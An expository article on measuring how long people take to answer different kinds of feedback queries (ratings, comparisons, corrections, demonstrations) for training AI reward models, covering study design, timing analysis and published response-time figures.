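# Measuring the human time cost of different feedback query types

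## Kinds of feedback query and where the time goes

A feedback query is one request to a person for a judgement or other input about an AI system's behaviour or output. Developers train systems on the answers when nobody can write down a formula for success, as with summarising an article well. People's working hours limit how many answers developers can collect. In an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human judgements (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). At that scale, each extra minute per judgement adds 1,000 hours of work. The oversight budget is the total number of human hours available for giving and checking feedback.

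Reward learning is the usual way to turn such answers into training. People judge outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs so that the ones people preferred come out higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. If R is the score, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

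$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The AI system is then trained against the reward model, which can score millions of outputs without human effort.

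A person's answer adds little information if the reward model already predicts it, as when the person prefers A and the model already scores A far above B. In active query selection, the learning system chooses which question to ask next. A common method is to train several reward models and ask people about the cases on which the models disagree most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats query selection as an experimental design problem of choosing which comparisons to ask for, and from whom, under a limited annotation budget.

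### The query types on one example

Suppose a language model summarises a 1,000-word newspaper article in 100 words. In the article, a town council votes to consult residents on closing a swimming pool. The summary gets the costs and background right but contains the sentence "The council has closed the pool." Eight kinds of query could get useful feedback on this summary.

| Query type | Definition | Applied to the summary |
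|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score or label for a single item, including yes/no and thumbs up or down | "4 out of 10" |
| Comparison | A choice of the better of two items | The person sees a second summary, which has the vote right but omits the costs, and picks it |
| Ranking | An ordering of three or more items | The person puts four summaries in order |
| Correction | A change the person makes to an output so that it becomes acceptable | "has closed the pool" becomes "will consult residents on closing the pool" |
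| Marking | Pointing out where an output is wrong or good, without rewriting it | The person highlights "has closed" |
| Justification | A stated reason for a judgement, as free text, highlighted passages or ticked categories | "It reports a proposal as a decision", or a tick beside "factual error" |
| Counterfactual query | A question about a changed case, such as what minimal edit would reverse the judgement | "I would accept it if 'has closed' read 'may close'" |
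| Demonstration | An example of the desired output, produced from scratch | The person writes a new 100-word summary |

Some of these query types are similar. A correction and a counterfactual answer may contain nearly the same words, but a correction has to leave the whole summary acceptable, so the person may also tidy the style, while a counterfactual answer identifies only what the verdict depended on. Names also vary in the literature. The 2023 survey uses "critique" for what is called a rating here, and it classes corrections as "improvements". Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, which falls between a comparison and a ranking.

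*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models nearly all feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the person sees both options, while in a demonstration the options are all the outputs the person could have produced, which nobody lists. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3. Four summaries have 24 possible orders, so ranking them carries at most 4.6 bits. Real answers provide less information than this, because people are inconsistent and because the reward model can often predict what they will choose.

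Comparisons are still the standard query, although they have the lowest ceiling of these. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the wider reason for using comparisons as an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. Even if comparisons are easier, they may not be quicker, because they give the person more to read.

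### Taking in, deciding, expressing

Response time is the number of seconds from the moment a query appears until the person submits the answer. It has three parts:

$$T = t_{\text{take in}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{express}}$$

The person reads the material (here the article and the summary), decides on an answer, and enters it by clicking, dragging, highlighting or typing.

A rough calculation for the swimming-pool summary shows how the split between reading time and response time changes with the type of query. In this example, a person reads four words a second, types 40 words a minute, and takes 2 seconds to click, 5 to highlight and 8 to drag four summaries into order. The correction is 12 words long, the justification 20 and the counterfactual answer 10, with the last two given straight after a rating. These round numbers are illustrative and leave out the time for deciding,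 which can't be calculated from word counts.

| Query | Taking in (s) | Expressing (s) | Total (s) | Total if the person already knows the article (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 275 | 2 | 277 | 27 |
| Comparison | 300 | 2 | 302 | 52 |
| Ranking of four | 350 | 8 | 358 | 108 |
| Marking | 275 | 5 | 280 | 30 |
| Correction | 275 | 18 | 293 | 43 |
| Rating with justification | 275 | 32 | 307 | 57 |
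| Rating with counterfactual answer | 275 | 17 | 292 | 42 |
| Demonstration | 250 | 150 | 400 | 150 |

Comparing two summaries doubles the summary reading, but not always the total time. For someone who has to read the article first, the second summary adds only 25 seconds to a task that already takes more than four and a half minutes. For someone who already knows the article, or who is judging style alone, the time nearly doubles. Ziegler and colleagues showed four options at once to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options.

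A correction adds typing, and a justification adds writing to reading that the person has already done. A demonstration is the only query type where giving the answer takes about as long as the reading, and its 150 seconds include only typing, not pauses to compose.

The time spent deciding is harder to estimate. Giving a thumbs-down to a summary with a glaring error takes almost no thought. Choosing between two summaries of similar quality takes more, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) notes that one response is rarely better than another in every respect. Deciding probably takes a larger share of the time in counterfactual queries than in any other type, because the person has to imagine several edits and check whether each would change their verdict before typing a few words.

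People start deciding while they read, so no log separates the parts cleanly. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study of clarifying questions, comes fairly close. It measured how long participants spent reviewing a model's response before they opened the evaluation questions, and separately how long they took from opening the questions to submitting. The first measurement covers most of the reading and the second covers all of the expressing, but either can include deciding.

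If a richer answer adds a fixed number of seconds, the percentage it adds to the total time should shrink as the material gets longer. Typing the 20-word justification takes 30 seconds, which adds 11% to the time for a rating if the person must read the article and 111% if they already know it. CH-Wang and colleagues saw something similar with annotators who read a query, a source document and two long responses. Marking passages and giving reasons took only 9% longer than a plain comparison. They suggest that annotators had already had to work out their reasons to make the comparison, so stating them took little extra time.

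The prediction could fail in two ways. First, people may skip the reading. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), annotators wrote conversations based on long passages. Those inside the organisation complained of "way too much reading and re-reading", while external annotators made no such complaint and read fewer passages per turn. Ziegler and colleagues likewise suspected that some of their labellers judged accuracy by checking whether a summary had copied its sentences from the source. When people skim, they spend less time reading, so a richer answer adds proportionally more time. Second, asking for reasons may change how people read. Someone who must explain why the summary is wrong may go back to the article for the line about the consultation, which adds reading time as well as typing time.

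### Time, information, money and effort

In this field, "cost" refers to four different quantities, and a query can be low on one and high on another.

Seconds per query is the response time, and it is rarely a single number. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes an analysis in which annotation time varied widely between queries and depended substantially on the annotator.

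Seconds per unit of information is a query's expected response time divided by the information it is expected to provide, the inverse of the information rate. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which words people regard as positive. In one of its queries, a person picks the most positive or most negative word from a list and labels it. In simulations, lists of ten words reduced the system's error faster per query than lists of three, but lists of three reduced it faster once the researchers counted the time that real participants needed for each query.

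The cost of a query depends on wages and contracts as well as on time. If a company pays a fixed price per item, a slow answer costs it no more than a quick one, but the worker earns less per hour. If it pays by the hour, the cost rises with the time taken, at a rate that depends on who can answer. A programmer judging code may take no longer than a crowd worker judging a summary and still cost several times as much.

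Felt effort, or cognitive load, is the mental effort a query demands. Researchers measure it by questionnaire or by performance on a second task. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat load, time and required knowledge as separate aspects of how easy feedback is to give. They note that time and load usually rise together, and that researchers sometimes use response time as a proxy for load. However, twenty seconds spent choosing between two equally flawed summaries may be more tiring than minutes spent reading a plain news article.

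Some papers assign effort by assumption. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) counts a comparison as one unit of effort and its own form of feedback as two, because a person first picks a bound to modify and then specifies the change. The paper separately reports measured seconds, which are safer for planning hours. The effort units are based on how many steps the researchers identified in the task, and two steps may not take twice as long as one.

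### Why counting queries hides time

Most research on active query selection measures efficiency by the number of queries, not by any of these four. The 2023 survey calls reducing that number crucial to limiting labelling cost, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to "minimize the number of queries to human labelers".

There are good reasons for this. *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation* (2023) acknowledges that annotation costs usually vary, but defends assuming a constant cost because it keeps attention on how much a method learns from each example. Many studies also test their methods on simulated feedback, which is instant, so researchers have no response times to measure.

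The number of queries is a fair proxy for hours only if queries take about equally long, and active selection tends to make their times differ. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that selection algorithms favour difficult and ambiguous items, which may need more effort from annotators. The 2023 survey describes an extreme case in which choosing the questions with the least predictable answers produces pairs of nearly equal quality, which are the hardest for a person to judge. Selection by expected information gain, by contrast, tends to favour questions that people can answer with confidence.

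The effect on a reported saving can be large. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matches or beats the results of non-adaptive methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. If people did the annotating and each selected query took them twice as long as an average one, the work would take a third of the original hours rather than a sixth. At six times as long, it would save no time. The time saving could also be larger than the data saving, because two of the selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which people can probably judge quickly.

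Bundled questions distort the count in a different way. The 2023 paper on binary questioning gives the example of asking whether three items are all positive. A "yes" labels all three, so it counts as one answer but three labelled items. The person still has to look at every item, and according to the paper, the true time probably lies somewhere between the two counts. Counting the training examples that a query produces can also mislead. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster than plain comparison per training pair, but they caution against simply counting pairs because different kinds may not be equally useful.

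The phrase "query cost" can mislead, because in the 2023 survey it means the computing time needed to generate a query. That time matters because a person may be waiting for the query. The survey's table of selection strategies covers factors such as uncertainty, simplicity and diversity, but has no column for how long a person takes to answer.

Other stand-ins for annotation time have the same weakness. *FOCAL* (2023), a video dataset with recorded annotation costs, lists earlier language studies that measured cost in sentences, tokens, brackets or parsing decisions. According to the 2022 survey, the ranking of selection strategies can change with the cost measure, and actual annotation time is probably the best measure, but recording it requires people to do the annotation.

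## Measuring response times in a controlled study

The earlier times for the swimming-pool summary are estimates based on word counts and assumed reading speeds. To measure the actual times, researchers need a study in which people answer different types of query about the same material.

This section uses two studies as models, partly because their researchers made opposite choices on several points. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, timed 144 online workers giving four types of feedback. Half worked on landings in a simple spaceflight game and half on image captions. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, analysed data from 136 people who checked written descriptions of short videos, each using one of four input methods.

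### Material, assignment and order

The first step is to hold the material constant so that only the query type varies. Researchers can draw every query from one pool of outputs and keep the instructions, screen layout and share of flawed outputs the same. Koppol and colleagues kept the number of buttons, task length and controls as similar as they could. They also used a simple version of each query type, such as a thumbs up or down instead of a ten-point scale.

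A study has to keep some differences between query types, such as the time spent reading the second output that a comparison requires. But participants' familiarity with the source document can hide the effect of query type. The second summary added little to the time of someone new to the newspaper article but nearly doubled it for someone who already knew the article. A study that mixes these two groups without recording who belongs to which will get a figure that doesn't accurately describe either group.

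The next choice is between a within-subject design, in which each person answers every type of query, and a between-subject design, in which each person answers only one. In a within-subject design, fast readers and slow typists affect all the types equally. A between-subject design needs more participants, but answering one type can't influence how a person answers another, and each person can answer enough queries to show how their speed changes. Koppol and colleagues used a within-subject design with five queries per type, while Shahriari and colleagues used a between-subject design with up to 100 clips per person.

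In either design, no participant should see the same output twice. Someone who has just corrected a summary already knows what is wrong with it and will rate it unusually quickly. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) avoided this by rotating 30 videos among 18 annotators. Each annotator labelled five videos from scratch and five different ones with a model's suggestions on screen.

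A within-subject study also has to counterbalance the order, because people get faster with practice and slower or more careless when tired. Four query types have 24 possible orders. Koppol and colleagues used all 24, which works out at three people per order in each task. A smaller study can use a balanced Latin square, which needs only four orders:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
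| A | Rating | Comparison | Correction | Marking |
| B | Comparison | Marking | Rating | Correction |
| C | Marking | Correction | Comparison | Rating |
| D | Correction | Rating | Marking | Comparison |

Each type appears once in every position and directly follows each of the other types once.

Counterbalancing spreads order effects evenly but does not remove them, and in a small study one tired person can change the result. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave, using a questionnaire, a long series of comparisons and open-ended comments. One participant gave comments straight after the comparisons and was still severely fatigued. That person's scores raised the average effort and frustration for comments above the averages for the questionnaire. Without those scores, both averages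 fell below the questionnaire's. Breaks between query types would help, as would running the most tiring type on a separate day.

Researchers should also randomise the order of items within each type. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe contrast effects, in which people see an item as more different from the previous one than it really is. A mediocre summary may get a higher rating, and perhaps a quicker one, after a terrible summary.

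Participants then need practice before the timed queries begin. Koppol and colleagues gave instructions, an example of a good response and a practice round before each query type. Shahriari and colleagues gave only two example trials, and their participants were still getting faster well after those. Gutiérrez and colleagues checked for this practice effect afterwards by repeating their comparison without each annotator's first four videos, and found a similar pattern.

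How much practice to give participants depends on how the measured times will be used. A company that asks each customer for feedback once needs to know how long beginners take, but a labelling team that will do the same task for months needs to know how long people take after practice. Five queries per type are probably too few to show that.

### Timing the answers and cleaning the data

The clock should start when the material has loaded and is visible, and stop when the person submits the answer. Questions about confidence or effort should come after it stops. Koppol and colleagues started timing when the game began or the image appeared. Many researchers don't report how they define response time. *How pre-processing decisions affect the reliability and validity of the approach–avoidance task*, a review of 163 psychology experiments, found that 42% did not give a definition. The rest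 used at least three, including the time until a movement began and the time until it ended.

A few events in between are worth logging, such as the first click or keypress in the answer area, each replay of a video, and each time the browser window loses focus. The first click or keypress roughly separates the time spent reading from the time spent expressing an answer.

The study should also include attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer, such as a summary of the wrong article. Kaufmann and colleagues list the shortcuts that survey researchers look for, including "straightlining", where a person picks the same option repeatedly. The checks should be equally common for every query type and equally hard to pass without reading.

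A single pass mark can remove careless participants from one group but keep them in another. Shahriari and colleagues excluded 13 of 149 participants because their average quality scores were below 60%. Half of the descriptions were fully correct, so someone who answered "yes" to everything in the yes/no version would score 50% and be excluded. In the error-selection version, participants earned credit for each part of a description they handled correctly, including correct parts they left unmarked. If descriptions have four parts, and if the score covered all the clips, as the order of the filtering steps suggests, someone who never marked an error would score about 76% and be kept. Keeping such participants could make error selection look faster than it is.

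Researchers also have to deal with idle time, such as when someone answers the phone with a query open. They should write down the rule for removing it before they see the data, so that they can't pick a rule that gives the result they want. A common rule deletes any time more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the average. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, showed that this makes the average too low, because response times have a long tail of slow but genuine answers and the rule cuts off part of it. The size of the bias depends on the number of answers.

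A stricter cut-off is not necessarily safer. *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* reports that slow outliers seem to be rare and overlap with valid times, and it recommends relatively extreme cut-offs, which exclude fewer answers. In one skewed distribution it uses as an example, a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would remove about 3% of answers, and a cut-off of 3.5 would remove about 1%.

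That advice comes from laboratory tasks with very short response times. Feedback queries can take minutes, and people often answer them at home, where interruptions are probably more common, so it is better to detect idle time directly than to guess it from the total time. The software can flag periods when the window is out of focus or when the person does not scroll, click or type. The limit on inactivity must be long enough to allow for reading. A person may spend most of the 250 seconds needed to read the newspaper article without touching the mouse, and a 60-second limit would count much of that time as idle.

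If researchers still want a cut-off on total time, they should set one for each query type. A shared cut-off mostly removes long answers to slow query types, which shrinks the difference the study is meant to measure. Running the analysis with and without the cut-off shows how much the results depend on it. Koppol and colleagues did this with a limit of three standard deviations and found one additional significant difference, while the rest of their timing results held.

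### Means, medians and a model of time

A study should report both the median and the mean. Suppose five corrections take 20, 22, 25, 28 and 155 seconds. The median, 25 seconds, better describes a typical correction. The mean, 50 seconds, is the right figure for budgeting, because 1,000 corrections with this pattern would take about 50,000 seconds, not 25,000. The gap between the two shows how much of the total comes from a few slow answers, as in the onPanda study of corrections covered later.

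Medians can also mislead when researchers compare conditions. *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* (Rousselet and Wilcox, 2020) explains that the median of a small sample tends to be higher than the true median when times are skewed. If each person gives 10 corrections and 100 ratings, corrections may look slower partly because there are fewer of them. Collecting equal numbers of answers for each query type avoids most of this bias, and Rousselet and Wilcox also propose a statistical adjustment for it. *Another Warning About Median Reaction Time*, a reply to their paper, is more sceptical about medians.

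Averages alone can't separate the effect of a query type from the effects of slow people, hard items and long texts. A mixed-effects model estimates them together. One suitable form, for person p and item i, is

$$\log T_{pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{type}} + \beta_1\,\text{order}_{pi} + \beta_2 \log(\text{length}_i) + u_p + w_i + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

Here u is how slow the person is in general, w is how slow the item is, and ε is the remaining variation. The logarithm shortens the long tail of response times and turns each effect into a percentage. If practice helps with some query types more than others, the model also needs a term for the interaction between query type and order. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) likewise favours hierarchical models, which keep every answer, over summarising each person's times as a single number. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues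 also fitted models of response time to choose queries.

Gutiérrez and colleagues used a model very close to this one. Their coefficient for working with suggestions was −0.263. Since e^−0.263 is 0.77, suggestions cut the time by about 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%). Each annotator contributed ten of the 180 labelling sessions and each video six, so a test that treated the sessions as independent would not have been a sound basis for the main result.

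Budgeting requires the mean response time, but converting a log-time model's prediction back into seconds gives roughly the median. If the log times are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, which makes it 38% higher when σ = 0.8.

### Accuracy and cognitive load

People may speed up because they have learned the task or because they have stopped trying, and researchers can't tell which from response times alone. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes crowd workers who spent less time judging whether the last statements were true than they spent on the first. The average time per document went from 222 seconds in the first batch to 168, 182 and 140 in the next three. The quality of judgements also fell in later batches, so at least some of the time saved may have come from less careful work.

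Fatigue can show in the labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts in seven batches after a training batch. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the annotators. Long runs became more common in the late batches where agreement fell most steeply. Anyone who logs answers in order can calculate run length without asking participants anything more. The measure only works if the items come in random order, since otherwise a run of identical labels may be correct.

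Slow answers are also not necessarily careful. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour. Six of them took longer without a measure of how well each function matched human preferences, but made worse choices.

To measure accuracy, researchers need some queries with known answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, told participants what the goal was and then asked for feedback that served it. From the answers they estimated a reliability coefficient, β, which extends the Bradley-Terry model:

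$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\beta\,(R(B) - R(A))\big)}$$

When β is 0, the person chooses at random. When β is 1, an output that leads by two points wins 88% of the time, as before, and when β is 0.25, it wins 62%. β can differ between query types. Seven people in a user study by Ghosal and colleagues gave close to the best possible answers to comparisons, but their demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, were less reliable. The study did not measure the time or mental effort that each type took, so one that recorded reliability, time and mental effort together would fill a gap.

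Researchers measure cognitive load in three main ways. With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people score mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and other aspects of a task. The Paas scale is a single question about mental effort, with nine possible answers. A secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour, measures load indirectly, on the theory that people react more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention.

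A feedback method that takes longer can still feel less demanding. Shankar and colleagues' participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds to give open-ended comments and 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in the questionnaire, yet they rated giving comments as less mentally and physically demanding.

Questionnaire scores are most useful when the same people rate every query type, because one person may give a 3 where another would give a 6. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares 12 people who answered preference queries with 12 people from an earlier study who guided a robot by hand. The average physical demand score was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for hand guiding, and differences in how people use the scale could not explain a gap that large. The comparison found no evidence that the queries were more mentally demanding, but with 12 people per group it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

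### Flying the lander and judging the videos

Koppol and colleagues gave each query type its own name and tested one version of it in each task.

| Query type | Name in the study | Lunar-lander task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Rating | Categorizing | Give a video of a flight a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
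| Comparison | Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Evaluating | Select the best part of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

Each task had 72 participants. Separate analyses of variance showed that response times differed between query types in both the lander task (F(3, 213) = 28.79, p < 0.001) and the caption task (F(3, 213) = 166.29, p < 0.001).

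In the lander task, marking was the slowest, followed by comparison. Demonstration and rating were faster, with no significant difference between them. In the caption task, marking was again the slowest, and the other three did not differ significantly. With outliers removed, typing a caption took longer than giving one a thumbs up or down.

Choosing between two videos took longer than flying the lander, probably because people had more to watch. If a flight lasts 20 seconds, a demonstration takes about 20 seconds, because the person has nothing to review first and decides what to do while flying. A rating takes 20 seconds of watching plus a click. A comparison can take 40 seconds of watching, and more if the person replays a video. Koppol and colleagues also suggest that people take mental shortcuts when they demonstrate, and don't consider every possible flight.

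The newspaper example gave the opposite order. Demonstrations are quick when producing an output takes no longer than watching one, as in a short game, and slow when people can read the output much faster than they can write it.

Marking was slow for a different reason. A person has to decide where the best stretch of a flight starts and ends, and the flight may have no obvious best part. Participants also found marking the most frustrating type in both tasks. They marked the best part of an output, not its errors, and nobody in the study rewrote anything. The result therefore doesn't show that rewriting an output is the slowest form of feedback, although Koppol and colleagues place corrections in the same "Evaluating" category as marking.

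The two measures of load disagreed. Participants said marking took the most mental effort in both tasks, but in the caption task they reacted to the colour-changing circle fastest while marking, which should mean marking was the least demanding type. The researchers suggest that people who spent longer on a query had more opportunities to respond to the circle. Flying the lander showed the reverse pattern, as people reacted more slowly than when rating but did not report finding it significantly harder. Perhaps this is because people can't look away while flying but can pause at any moment while moving a slider.

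Watching for the circle may also have lengthened the response times, and not necessarily by the same amount for each query type, because people did it during the same queries that the researchers timed. A study that needs response times in seconds for planning could use the secondary task on some of the queries and time only the others.

Participants did not always prefer the faster query types. In the lander task, they ranked comparison above rating, although comparison took longer. In the caption task, they ranked rating first.

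### Reviewing a hundred video descriptions

Shahriari and colleagues tested a longer session. Each participant had 30 minutes to watch up to 100 short clips and review a description of each, such as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs". One group gave ratings by answering yes or no to whether the description was correct. Another did marking, which meant selecting the wrong words. A third made corrections by replacing the wrong words with the right ones. The fourth used free text and could rewrite the description or add detail.

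Response times differed significantly between feedback methods (F(3, 132.69) = 94.9, p < 0.001). Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by error selection. Error correction and free text were slower than both, with no significant difference between them over the whole session. Selecting errors was quicker than correcting them, as we would expect if correction adds typing to the work of finding the error.

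All four groups sped up, most sharply between the first 25 clips and the second 25, and then the times for most methods levelled off. Quality did not fall significantly over the first three quarters of the session, so the early gain in speed seems to come from practice. The early drop in response times also suggests that Koppol and colleagues, who used five queries per type, timed people while they were still speeding up the most.

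Free text had the highest quality scores for the first three quarters, but in the last quarter its score dropped below those of error selection and error correction. Its response times also kept falling, until it was faster than error correction. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people had either learned to write descriptions more efficiently or grown tired and written less. Since quality fell as people sped up, fatigue seems to explain at least part of the change. However, free-text answers could earn extra points for correct details that the original lacked, so the score would fall if people stopped adding optional detail, even if they caught just as many errors.

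The time limit may also have exaggerated the late speed-up. Anyone who averaged more than 24 seconds per clip ran out of time before clip 76, so the last quarter includes only the quicker participants. More people probably ran out of time with a slow method like free text than with yes/no. Comparing early and late times only among people who finished would show how much this matters.

The researchers then tested how useful each kind of feedback was to two AI models that process video and text. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on new examples) and asked the models whether descriptions were accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

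| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Yes/no | 80 | 65 |
| Error selection | 80 | 57 |
| Error correction | 84 | 68 |
| Free text | 90 | 75 |

Free text did best with both models, but yes/no answers did as well as or better than error selection and took less time. In another test, a language model turned the shorter forms of feedback into full sentences before training. This raised the result for error correction with Video-LLaVA from 68% to 82%, above the result for free text. The rewriting made the results for yes/no and error selection worse, because the language model had to guess the right description. Automatically rewritten corrections might therefore be a better use of time than free text for some models.

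These accuracy figures are weak evidence, though. The researchers used 80 clips for training, 10 for validation and only 10 for testing, so one unusual video could change how the methods rank. A more basic problem is that the prompts contained the person's feedback. In the yes/no version, for example, the prompt stated that a user had called the description incorrect and asked the model whether it was correct. A model could do well by repeating the person's answer. The test measures how well a model uses feedback on the clip it is given, but most developers want to know how well it has learned to handle clips that nobody has reviewed.

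Shahriari and colleagues divided the response times by the number of parts in each description and by the length of the clip. This makes clips easier to compare, but the paper does not give the original seconds, so a planner can use it to rank the methods but not to estimate hours. Dividing by clip length also assumes that the whole response time grows in proportion to it. If someone watches a clip once and then spends 12 seconds typing a correction, a 10-second clip takes 22 seconds, or 2.2 per second of video, and a 30-second clip takes 42 seconds, or 1.4. The same typing makes the response look slower on the short clip. Including clip length as a term in a model of response time, as in the formula above, avoids this.

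### How dropping error-free items changes the estimate

The main analysis left out the half of the descriptions that were completely correct, because Shahriari and colleagues wanted to compare how people give active feedback, and a person who sees a correct description has nothing to select or rewrite. They repeated the analysis with these items included and reached the same conclusions about how the methods compare. However, an estimate of hours also depends on the size of the difference between methods, and a reviewer still has to watch the clip and read the description to find that nothing is wrong.

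An invented data set shows the effect. Suppose reviewers check ten descriptions, five correct and five with errors, by rating or by correction.

| Query type | Seconds on five correct items | Seconds on five flawed items | Mean, flawed only | Mean, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 11, 12, 12, 13, 17 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Correction | 12, 13, 13, 14, 18 | 22, 25, 28, 33, 42 | 30 | 22 |

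Leaving out the correct items raises the estimate for a correction from 22 seconds to 30. In this example it lowers the estimate for a rating from 12 seconds to 11, because a person can answer "no" at the first error but has to check everything before answering "yes". A correction then seems to take 2.7 times as long as a rating, but the ratio over all items is 1.8. For 1,000 descriptions, the planner would set aside 8.3 hours for corrections but need only 6.1.

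*Unbiased post-error slowing in interference tasks*, a psychology paper about how people slow down after mistakes, gives a formula for this kind of bias. When half the trials should be fast and half slow, the bias is the difference between the slow and fast averages, multiplied by how far the actual share of slow trials is from half. In the correction row, correct items take 14 seconds on average and flawed ones take 30, a difference of 16. Dropping all the correct items raises the share of flawed items from 50% to 100%, which gives a bias of 8 seconds, the whole gap between 22 and 30.

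The same approach lets a planner adjust for a different error rate. If a share p of the outputs contain errors, the expected time per item is

$$T = p\,T_{\text{flawed}} + (1 - p)\,T_{\text{correct}}$$

If only 10% of the descriptions contained errors, a correction query would take 15.6 seconds on average. The 30-second figure for flawed descriptions alone would be nearly double that. If a study reports separate times for flawed and correct items, planners can calculate the average time for their own system's error rate.

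## Time figures for ratings, comparisons and rankings

Published times for judgements that require no writing range from about 3 seconds to more than an hour. Most of this spread comes from how long the material takes to read or watch. Query type also matters, but neither ratings nor comparisons are always quicker.

### From three seconds to an hour

The shortest times come from material that people can take in at a glance. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, asked six Microsoft employees to judge how relevant web pages were to 51 search queries. The median rating took 6.33 seconds and the median comparison took 2.87. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed 20 people one- to two-second clips of simulated robots. Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, or about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison.

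Pictures tend to take longer. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and slightly less to make a comparison. A very small study of artworks, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), reports 25 to 29 seconds for a rating and 8 to 14 for a comparison. It lists identical times for judging beauty and for judging liking, so each time may cover both questions together. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as brushwork and composition. The experts' median times were 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings and 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. The interface enforced minimum viewing times, which may have slowed some experts.

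Judging conversations takes about a minute or more. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took 56 to 57 seconds on average to choose a category for each item, with medians of 47 to 48. The researchers removed pauses longer than 30 seconds, which may have excluded some reading time as well as breaks. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how 300 people read pairs of chatbot responses. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, and participants spent about a third of a second per word on the responses. If that per-word figure covers every word, reading the two responses took roughly 90 seconds. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it, and some complained that this slowed them down.

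Professional work takes the longest to judge. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring one output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that add or subtract points. A comparison of two long responses took 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes (a later section covers long responses and justifications). In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on realistic tasks from many occupations, each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts in each occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They also wrote detailed justifications, so the hour may include some writing.

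| Study | Material | People | Rating (s) | Comparison (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carterette and colleagues | Web pages | 6 | 6.3 (median) | 2.9 (median) |
| White and colleagues | Clips of 1–2 seconds | 20 | 4.3 (mean) | 6.9 (mean) |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Images with captions | 8 | About 10 (mean) | Slightly less |
| *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* | Artworks | 5 | 25–29 | 8–14 |
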